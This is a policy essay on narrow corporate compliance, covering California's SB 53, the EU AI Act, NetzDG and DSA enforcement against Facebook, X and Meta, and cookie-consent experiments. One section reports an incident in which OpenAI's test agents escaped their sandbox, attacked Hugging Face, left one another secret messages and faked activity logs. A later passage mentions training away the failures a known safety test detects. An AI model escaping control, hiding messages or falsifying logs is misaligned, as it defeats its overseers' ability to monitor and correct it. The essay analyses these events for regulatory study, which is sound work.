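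In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the line to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government told Nvidia 16 months later, in April 2025, that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, which made it hard to say what purpose of the export controls the H20 had undermined.

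Nvidia's redesign was easy to see because customers can measure a chip's speed. Only the developer knows how many operations went into a model, so staying just under a compute threshold would be harder to detect. The US government could also stop sales of a product by writing to the company, while California would have to pass a bill to respond.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Companies can also influence a definition before it becomes law. A bill analysis from September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". These are among the main ones:

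| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Reportable incidents | Some categories did not require harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summary for the state |
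| Adjusting which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The changes to the revenue threshold and the penalties reinforce each other. Together, they reduce the fine risked by the smallest company with the full duties from about 10% of its annual revenue to 0.2%.

Legislators also exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The second change matters because a contracted outside tester may be best placed to notice that a company is following a rule only on paper.

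The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill. Three more groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The committee's analysis is good evidence that industry opposition narrowed the law, but it doesn't record who asked for which change, so it can't show that a particular developer secured an exemption for itself.

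A serious argument for compromise was that the alternative to a narrow SB 53 may have been another veto. Governor Newsom had vetoed Senator Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. That bill would have required safety protocols before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings.

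### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. OpenAI later connected the attack to its test and announced this publicly.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act required no report because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The act also excludes some behaviour during safety evaluations. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that an official of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

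The first reason is strong for three of the four kinds of incident in the statute, because each of them requires harm. The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Only this kind has an exclusion for evaluations, and the exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking and had not asked the models to deceive the company.

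So there is a plausible argument that OpenAI did have to report the incident. The argument became stronger in late August, after the hearing, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report on the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But under the last part of the definition, the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe on the scale the act describes. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to steal the answers to a test.

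If the official's reading is right, OpenAI complied with the reporting duty without filing a report. The legislature wanted the government to learn of serious incidents promptly, but in this case the state depended on what the company chose to announce. OpenAI voluntarily served part of that purpose by disclosing the attack and letting outsiders investigate, but it could also set the terms of the investigation. The investigators examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

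The Office of Emergency Services defended the limit, telling Mission Local that the act isn't meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". It is reasonable to exclude incidents such as stolen passwords, since reports of them could overwhelm a state office, but the argument is weaker for a case in which a developer lost control of its models and they attacked another company.

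Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text partly supports him, because it defined a reportable incident by an increased risk of critical harm, and a model acting without a user's request could qualify even if it injured nobody. But the increase in risk had to be demonstrable, so OpenAI could have objected under that bill too.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

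On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of those incidents, under which a model's conduct would count only if it could both get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not agents that took over a public website with no confidential data on it. It also wouldn't cover an attack on OpenAI's own systems, since OpenAI isn't a third party. Yet a model that seizes control of its developer's computers may be more dangerous than one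 that reads another company's files.

Some critics doubted the company's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that the extra costs could protect established developers from smaller competitors, though he added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones. SB 53's high revenue threshold weakens the objection about costs, provided the new duties apply only to large developers.

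Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, welcomed the central request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. OpenAI made the request in the final days of the legislative session, which left little time to pass legislation.

### Why California sued under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. That month, 15 attorneys general demanded in a letter that OpenAI preserve its records (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

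The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office is based on two much older and broader laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. Neither has a list of reportable incidents or a compute threshold, so the complaint doesn't depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident.

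The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Under SB 53, developers must report an incident as a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

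The complaint's caption cites the two older laws but not SB 53, and its introduction doesn't name the act either. The state can still use a breach of SB 53 to prove its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which makes a business practice "unlawful" if it violates another statute. The allegations about misleading statements and broken policies come close to two things SB 53 forbids large developers to do. But a company's internal policies may go beyond its published framework, and breaking a policy that does wouldn't necessarily breach the act.

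The older laws also give the state more useful remedies. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while a judge in a nuisance case can order a company to change how it tests its models. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each customer the defendant misled.

The breadth of these laws makes the outcome hard to predict. California courts have upheld a large public nuisance judgment against companies that promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court threw out a similar claim over opioids because it thought the claim stretched nuisance law too far. A developer might also argue that it had no fair notice of what safe testing required. That objection would be stronger if the state were punishing OpenAI for failing to file a report. Most companies know without a statute that they shouldn't let their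 software break into another company's computers.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General on safety standards for the whole industry. Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, which may make the lawsuit look selective but doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

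### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but its definition fits those models poorly. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI *system* that leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
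- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it. A provider could therefore argue that a model in training isn't yet a system. This argument would be weak for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had given its models tools and let them act. It would be stronger if a thief copied a model's weights before the developer had built anything around the model.

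The required outcomes are a bigger obstacle. If a model escapes its developer's control and the developer stops it in time, none of the listed outcomes has occurred, although a regulator would want to know how it escaped. An attack that exposes personal data could count as a breach of fundamental rights, but if it exposes only a company's confidential test answers, the provider could say that no serious harm has occurred.

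The Code of Practice partly fixes this. Its signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the Code expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit that description. But companies that don't sign have to follow only the Act, so the Code's better definition doesn't apply to the developers least willing to accept it.

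### Gaps that companies sought and gaps that nobody planned

The European mismatch looks like an accident of drafting. The Commission wrote its definition of a serious incident in 2021 for products such as medical software and recruitment tools, and legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models two years later. The 2021 draft also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm. Legislators removed those words, but nothing suggests that they had frontier models in mind.

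California's gap is different because legislators knew about the danger. The Assembly committee wrote that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and quoted experts who warned that models might learn to evade oversight. The legislature still limited some incident categories to actual harm, as part of a package meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. It isn't clear which categories changed, so the earlier draft might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, but there is no public evidence that it asked for this limit. It is fairest to say that industry opposition narrowed the incident rules and that OpenAI later benefited from how narrow they were.

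Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the annual review the act requires covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, so the Department of Technology doesn't have to consider whether the list of reportable incidents is too short.

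## How platforms have met content moderation rules

AI safety laws are too new to have produced many rulings. Governments have regulated social media for longer, so complaint figures, fines and court judgments show how companies responded. Most of this evidence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) and the EU's Digital Services Act, which replaced most of NetzDG in 2024. Like SB 53, both laws rely heavily on companies to publish information about their own conduct.

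### Facebook's separate complaint form

NetzDG required large social networks to deal quickly with complaints about criminal content, such as incitement to hatred. In the clearest cases, they had 24 hours to remove a post. They had to give users an easily recognisable and directly accessible way to complain. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish regular reports on the number of complaints and how they handled them.

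Facebook put a button next to each post for reporting violations of its own community standards, but users who wanted to complain under NetzDG had to find a separate form elsewhere on the site. Twitter put the NetzDG option in its ordinary reporting menu. *Regulating transparency?* (Wagner, Rozgonyi et al., 2020) compared the two designs and the resulting reports, and asked whether Facebook's design was a dark pattern, an interface that steers users towards a choice they would otherwise be less likely to make.

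Facebook reported 1,048 complaints for the second half of 2018, according to The Hans India's *Facebook fined 2 million euros by German authorities*, while Twitter and YouTube each reported well over a quarter of a million for the whole year. Even if only half of those came in the same six months, Twitter and YouTube each reported more than a hundred times as many complaints as Facebook for that period.

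In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million because its report for the first half of 2018 was incomplete (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). Facebook had counted only the complaints that users made on its form for the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). CFO reported that the office found Facebook had steered people with complaints about illegal content towards the community-standards button by not making clear that the NetzDG form was the right one. CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019) describes the form as hidden. The office said that a company with several reporting channels must count the complaints from all of them.

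Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law, but that the law "lacks clarity". Its reading had some basis, because a user who flags a post as spam hasn't alleged a crime. But a user who flags a death threat with the only button in view is probably complaining about illegal content, and Facebook's figures omitted those complaints.

The public lost a way to compare the companies, but the low count doesn't show that Facebook left more illegal posts online. Facebook removed many posts under its own standards, and a complaint button that is easy to use also attracts unfounded complaints.

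When the German government (2020) proposed amendments to NetzDG, it judged that the law had generally worked. The amended law, passed in 2021, also required the complaint procedure to be easy to use and recognisable to people while they are looking at the post. The legislature had to specify where the button should go because the original wording, "directly accessible", had not been enough.

### Reasons for every moderation decision

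The Digital Services Act requires a platform to send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account. The statement says what the platform did and on what facts, whether it used automation, and which law or company rule the user broke. All but the smallest platforms must also submit each statement to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Earlier transparency reports gave only aggregate figures for six months or more, according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024), so outsiders could hardly study individual decisions.

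The platforms supplied the statements, and *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analysed 156 million of them from a two-month period. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, formerly Twitter. One of the most common reasons given was that the content fell outside the "scope of platform service". This category has proper uses, such as for posts in a language that the service doesn't support, but it gives readers very little information about what was wrong with a post.

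*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo et al., 2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. For example, X reported no automated decisions in the database, although its own report described some.

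Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023. They found that transparency had improved in some ways, but that the database's structure gave platforms a lot of discretion over what to reveal. Trujillo and three co-authors returned to the subject in 2025 with 1.58 billion moderation actions from the eight months around the 2024 European elections. They found no significant change in moderation around the vote, but couldn't tell whether the platforms had done nothing special or the database couldn't show what they had done. They also found that the problems from the first months remained.

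A company that files a statement for each of millions of posts but picks a vague category for them has arguably done what the filing duty literally requires, even if the statements may not be "clear and specific". However, the Commission designed the template, and Trujillo and colleagues found that it did not fully fit what platforms needed to report, so some of the vagueness is probably not deliberate. The Commission has since aligned the categories in the database with those in the companies' periodic reports, which should make contradictions between the two easier to find.

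### X's advertising repository

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found three breaches, concerning X's advertising repository, its "verified" badge and its treatment of researchers.

Article 39 of the Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public repository of the advertisements they show. The repository must have a "searchable and reliable tool that allows multicriteria queries", and software must be able to query it through an application programming interface (API). It must include each advertisement's content, who paid for it and how the advertiser targeted it, and platforms must keep this information for a year after the advertisement last appeared. According to the Act's recitals, the repository is meant to let the public and regulators study risks such as scams and disinformation.

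X's advertisement search tool had three fields, and users had to choose one EU country, one advertiser and a period of time. X argued that the tool allowed multicriteria queries because it used three criteria. But users could not search for a phrase in an advertisement or for the person who had paid for it. A researcher looking for an unknown scam campaign would first need to know the scammer's account name.

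The search was also slow. The user's browser checked 100 times, at two-second intervals, whether a report was ready, so even an empty report took 200 seconds. When Commission staff bypassed the delay, they got reports in 15 seconds without errors. A researcher following 50 advertisers across all 27 EU countries would need 1,350 reports, which would take 75 hours at X's speed and under six hours at the Commission's. X said it had not slowed the tool deliberately and that its technical architecture explained the response time. The Commission answered that a company has to build an architecture that allows it to comply.

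X delivered the results as a spreadsheet file. It said this format was convenient for analysis and pointed out that Article 39 doesn't forbid it. X also read "reliable" as a duty to make reasonable efforts, not to achieve a result. The Commission replied partly from the wording of the article, which mentions reasonable efforts only for accurate and complete information and requires the repository to be available on the platform's own interface. On the search fields, the Commission relied more on the article's purpose. It wrote that accepting X's reading would make the duty "ineffective in achieving its express objective".

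The search fields are a good example of literal compliance, because X's tool arguably satisfied the wording of the rule. Other failings were simpler. The API returned an error message, even to a tester who had paid $100 for a subscription. X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed in July 2024, but the Commission got the same result in February 2025. A researcher in Paris drew a random sample of 250 advertisements that X had shown to French users and found only 58% of them in the repository, an omission that no reading of Article 39 allows.

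X also argued that other platforms offered similar tools. The Commission rejected this argument on the grounds that one company's failings do not excuse another's, and noted that it was also investigating TikTok and AliExpress. According to the Romanian regulator ANCOM, TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments to improve its repository.

### An audit that passed the repository

The Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In 2024, X's auditors reached a positive conclusion on its advertising repository, and X cited this in its defence.

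The auditors' own report contained evidence against that conclusion. They had tried the API and got an error message, and they described the search output as "overly challenging for the average user". The Commission said it didn't have to accept an audit at face value, and that the failed test alone indicated a breach.

The 2025 audit gave no conclusion on any duty that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors have some reason to stay out of a live case, since their opinion could conflict with the regulator's within months. But readers most need an independent opinion on these duties. The 2024 audit concluded that the repository complied, but someone who read only the conclusions of the 2025 audit would learn nothing about its compliance.

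### X's blue badge

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, a blue badge meant that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. X kept the badge and the word "verified" but gave them to paying subscribers. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to learn what the badge meant.

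Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. X argued, correctly, that the Act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. It also said that news coverage had told users about the new meaning, and that the Commission had stretched the word "decisions" to cover mere impressions. In the Commission's view, people decide whether an account is authentic, and X had misled them by calling accounts verified without verifying them. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, makes the same distinction between a duty to verify and a ban on falsely suggesting it.

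X complained that the Commission had never tested the badge on average European users. The Commission relied partly on a survey of Americans, but thought the deception too obvious to need such a test. That reasoning is convincing for the word "verified", but skipping the test would be harder to defend with a subtler design.

X has since changed the label to "premium", according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). This is an easy fix, but it serves the purpose of Article 25 because the new label describes what the subscriber bought.

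### Researchers' access and X's appeal

The Act also gives qualified researchers access to public data on the largest platforms. Fabbri reports that X opened an application form but approved nobody before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by that May. X rejected some applicants only because they worked outside the EU, even though they were studying risks inside it. The form is much like the unread inbox that would satisfy a literal reading of SB 53.

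In February 2026, X.AI Holdings, which owned X when the Commission made its decision, asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision. Among other things, it argues that the Commission read Articles 25 and 39 too broadly, failed to take account of how new the alleged infringements were, and was wrong to treat Musk and several companies as a single provider (EUR-Lex, 2026, *X.AI Holdings v Commission*). In September the US Justice Department applied to support the case, accusing the Commission of regulatory overreach, and the Commission said it would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

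Meanwhile, X has to fix the repository and researchers' access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan, in which X promised better search features, faster responses and a working API within six months, followed by an independent audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient because of its audit measures. The board had good reason to worry, since the 2024 auditors had passed a repository whose API they couldn't use.

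### Meta's feed that reset itself

Facebook and Instagram normally choose posts by profiling, which means predicting from a person's past behaviour what will hold their attention. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one alternative that doesn't use profiling. Where there are several options, Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred one directly and easily at any time.

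Meta offered a chronological feed, which satisfied the most literal reading of Article 38, that an option must exist. But the profiled feed came back whenever a user closed and reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, arguing that users had no lasting choice and that Meta had made the alternative hard to find.

In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta in urgent proceedings. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that someone who moves from one section to another has not deliberately chosen to return to profiling. The court found that making people choose "again and again" was incompatible with the text of Article 27(3) and also defeated the article's purpose, because it caused "choice fatigue". It therefore didn't have to put purpose above wording. Meta's position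 complied with the letter of Article 38 only if one ignored Article 27(3).

The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, and also that any order should end after the Dutch elections that month. Fabbri takes these two arguments together as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. That goes too far, since lawyers often argue in the alternative, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline. Meta said bugs delayed the changes until mid-March for about 4% of users.

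The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders in March. By then Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding of a breach, though it said it still disagreed and would contest it in full proceedings. The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, equal to 100 days of noncompliance at €100,000 a day, because the old limit gave Meta too little incentive to comply.

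The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small arrow beside the words "For You" failed to show users where the other feed was, finding that people commonly recognise this symbol as a drop-down menu. It did not rule on the complaint that the chronological version lacked useful functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint.

Meta says the Commission, not national courts, should handle the matter, and a spokesperson told PYMNTS that such cases threaten the EU's harmonised regulatory system. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review questions of law but not of fact. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands.

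### Cleaning up what regulators search for

Meta also runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, which regulators and journalists use to look for scams. On 31 December 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal company documents, that Meta had studied how people in Japan searched the library while Japanese officials were pressing it to act against fraudulent advertisements. Staff identified the most popular search terms and celebrity names, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, part of the aim was to make such content harder for regulators, investigators and journalists to find. Reuters reported that Meta later used the method in other countries.

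Meta spokesperson Andy Stone answered that the company removed these advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer for users to see. That is a fair answer for the advertisements Meta deleted, but it doesn't show that scams became equally rare among the advertisements nobody searched for.

Suppose a library contains 1,000 scams and the usual searches find 100 of them. If a company deletes 90 of those 100, a regulator who repeats the searches sees a 90% fall, though the total number of scams has fallen by only 9%. The company has not lied, but the regulator can no longer learn much about the remaining scams from those searches. A developer could get the same result with an AI model by training away the failures that a well-known safety test detects.

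Reuters' documents describe an attempt to do well on a check, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict once regulators began to rely on that check. They don't describe a failure to keep a library, and they don't by themselves establish that any law was broken.

### Grok's paywall

In early January 2026, X users asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis, and Grok often did so. On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Free users could still make images in the separate Grok app and on its website.

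X said that the limit would help it hold abusers to account, presumably because the company has subscribers' payment details. The limit probably reduced the number of images, but it did not protect the women in the photographs from anyone willing to pay. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

The paywall was closer to weak compliance with a broad rule than to literal compliance with a specific one, since no law required a paywall. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. xAI could have called the paywall proportionate, but it is hard to see how it was effective when subscribers could continue.

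Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's Attorney General opened another on 14 January. The same day, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

The Dutch foundation Offlimits also went to court in February. In the Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), a judge banned Grok and X from generating or spreading undressing images and child sexual abuse material. The ban covers images of people who live in the Netherlands, and the making and spreading of images there. It applies to the images themselves, so xAI can't comply by changing who is allowed to make them.

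### What carries over to frontier AI

Authorities found breaches in the disputes over Facebook's complaint figures, X's platform and Meta's feed. The findings against X and Meta are still open to challenge.

| Case | Who found what | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's NetzDG report | Federal Office of Justice found a breach | Incomplete count, resting on a narrow reading |
| Statements of reasons | Researchers found vague and inconsistent data | Possible literal compliance, partly the template's fault |
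| X's search tool | Commission found a breach | Literal compliance that the regulator rejected |
| X's broken API and missing advertisements | Commission found a breach | Plain breach |
| X's "verified" badge | Commission found a breach | Deceptive design, with a dispute over what counts as a decision |
| Meta's resetting feed | Two Dutch courts ruled against Meta in urgent proceedings | Breach of wording and purpose |
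| Meta's advertisement library | Reuters reported it from internal documents | Alleged gaming of a check |
| Grok's paywall | A Dutch court later banned the images | Weak response to a broad duty |

Outsiders could investigate most of these cases without the company's help. Anyone could open Instagram and watch the feed reset, and a researcher with a sample of advertisements could show how many were missing from X's repository. Outsiders can check compliance with some AI duties just as easily. They can see whether a developer published a system card on time, and they can test a released model. But they can seldom check how a developer monitors its own staff's use of a model, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

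Platforms also make so many decisions that suspicious patterns show up in the totals. A regulator that sees 1,048 complaints at one company and hundreds of thousands at its rivals knows which company to investigate. Frontier developers release few models and will probably file few incident reports under SB 53, but comparing developers could still help with broader categories of incidents. If several developers disclose dozens of cases in which agents escaped their controls and another discloses none, the regulator should ask how that company looks for such cases.

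Platform regulators are still maturing. The Commission took almost two years from opening its case to fining X, and the court challenge continues. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a ruling that took as long would concern a model few people still used. The urgent procedure in Amsterdam was much faster because a private group could bring the case and the judge could attach a daily penalty. Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalty.

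The Commission's way of reading the law applies more directly to AI developers, because the Commission also enforces the AI Act. X said it couldn't know what "multicriteria" meant without official guidance. The Commission replied that the law bound X anyway, and that waiting for guidelines would have delayed enforcement for a long time. An AI developer that makes the same complaint about "adequate" cybersecurity can expect the same answer, unless the General Court rules for X.

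X also objected to the Commission's use of statements from X's own risk assessments against it, warning that this would teach companies to write less in them. Regulators can't ignore an admission just because a company volunteered it. But the objection is stronger for AI, because regulators can see much less of an AI developer's work than of a social network's and would lose more information if developers started writing shorter system cards.

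## How websites and AI companies have met consent rules

Meta's resetting feed offered people a choice in a form they could hardly use. Websites that ask visitors to accept tracking do something similar on a much larger scale. Researchers can measure this more precisely than most kinds of compliance, because a program can record the consent requests on thousands of sites and an experimenter can show different people different versions of the same request. AI developers have faced the same body of law because they train models on what people post online.

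### What counts as consent

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores anything on a visitor's device that the service doesn't strictly need. In practice this mostly concerns cookies, small files that can let advertisers recognise the same browser on different sites. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, sets the standard for that consent. Consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

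The GDPR says that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but it doesn't say outright that refusing must be as easy as accepting. Regulators had to derive that from the words "freely given". A site could therefore put "Accept all" on the first page of its banner, put the refusal behind a link called "Settings", and argue that visitors had a choice. In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined 300 consent notices that news sites had built to comply with the GDPR, and concluded that the designs circumvented the law's intent. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that they found dark patterns in 297 of the notices.

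Other sites didn't even satisfy the wording of the consent rules. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the banners of 680 popular British websites that got their banners from one of the five leading consent management platforms. Only 11.8% of the sites met the three minimum conditions the researchers checked: consent took a deliberate act, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and about a third treated scrolling, visiting the page or something similar as consent.

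Some of these designs are much easier to defend than others, and visitors can't see the worst ones at all.

| Design | Can the visitor see it? | Standing under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | Yes | Plain breach, since the GDPR's recitals rule them out |
| Refusal on a second page | Yes | Arguable from the text alone, but French rulings forbid it |
| A brighter "accept" button | Yes | Disputed: the British regulator objected to it, while the French one has no rule on colour |
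| Recording consent before the visitor chooses | No | Plain breach |
| Setting advertising cookies after a refusal | No | Plain breach |

### Experiments on banner design

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors. The first varied the position of the consent notice. In the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 2.9% when it was a thin bar across the top of the screen and 9.6% when the bar was across the bottom. The top and bottom bars are the most common positions on real sites. Position matters a good deal when a site treats silence as consent, which was the case for more than a quarter of the notices in the researchers' survey of popular EU sites.

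In the second experiment, some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with every box empty, while others saw the same list with every box ticked. Among those who made a decision, 0.16% accepted everything when the boxes were empty, compared with 83.55% when they were ticked. Hardly anyone changed the boxes, so the default largely determined the result. The experiment covered only one shopping site, but the platform Cookiebot gave the researchers about 3 million records from 2,000 other websites, and the acceptance rates there were similar, at 5.59% with empty boxes and 98.84% with ticked ones.

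These numbers are weak evidence of what people want. Of 61 survey respondents who had clicked on the notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them. Many people also misunderstood the question, with 28 of 94 thinking that declining would lock them out of the website.

The third experiment tested the text. A link to the privacy policy made no significant difference, and mentioning "cookies" instead of "your data" made only a small one. A company could therefore write much better explanations and still get similar answers.

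Nouwens and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the option to refuse consent. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent banners into the websites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants went past the first page only 6.9% of the time. The researchers recruited this small sample from a personal network and a university mailing list, so the result needed a larger test.

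The French data protection regulator, CNIL, wanted evidence it could use in its own decisions, and its staff helped to design and write *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024). The study sent 3,947 people in France to three mock shopping sites and assigned each person one of six cookie banners. When the accept and refuse buttons were equal, 17% refused or customised their choices, compared with 4% when refusing required a visit to the second page.

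In the best newer experiment, *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 Americans and observed them in their own browsers. A browser extension showed participants consent banners, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. Each time a participant visited a new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random. It passed the participant's choice to the site where it could, which gave participants a reason to choose as they normally would.

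| Experiment | Setting | Effect of moving refusal off the first page |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 40 people, own browsing | Acceptance rose by 22–23 points |
| Bielova and colleagues | 3,947 people, mock shops | Refusing or customising fell from 17% to 4% |
| Farronato and colleagues | 563 people, assigned sites | Refusal fell by 17.8 points, from 24% |
| Farronato and colleagues | The same people, own browsing | Refusal fell by 9.4 points, from 14% |

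Across the experiments, hiding the option to refuse removes most refusals, but not all of them become acceptances. On Farronato and colleagues' assigned sites, acceptance rose by only 8.3 percentage points. Other people closed the banner, or opened the settings and allowed some of the cookies. A site may also gain from closed banners, because most American websites treat closing the banner as acceptance, while just over half of the participants believed it meant refusing.

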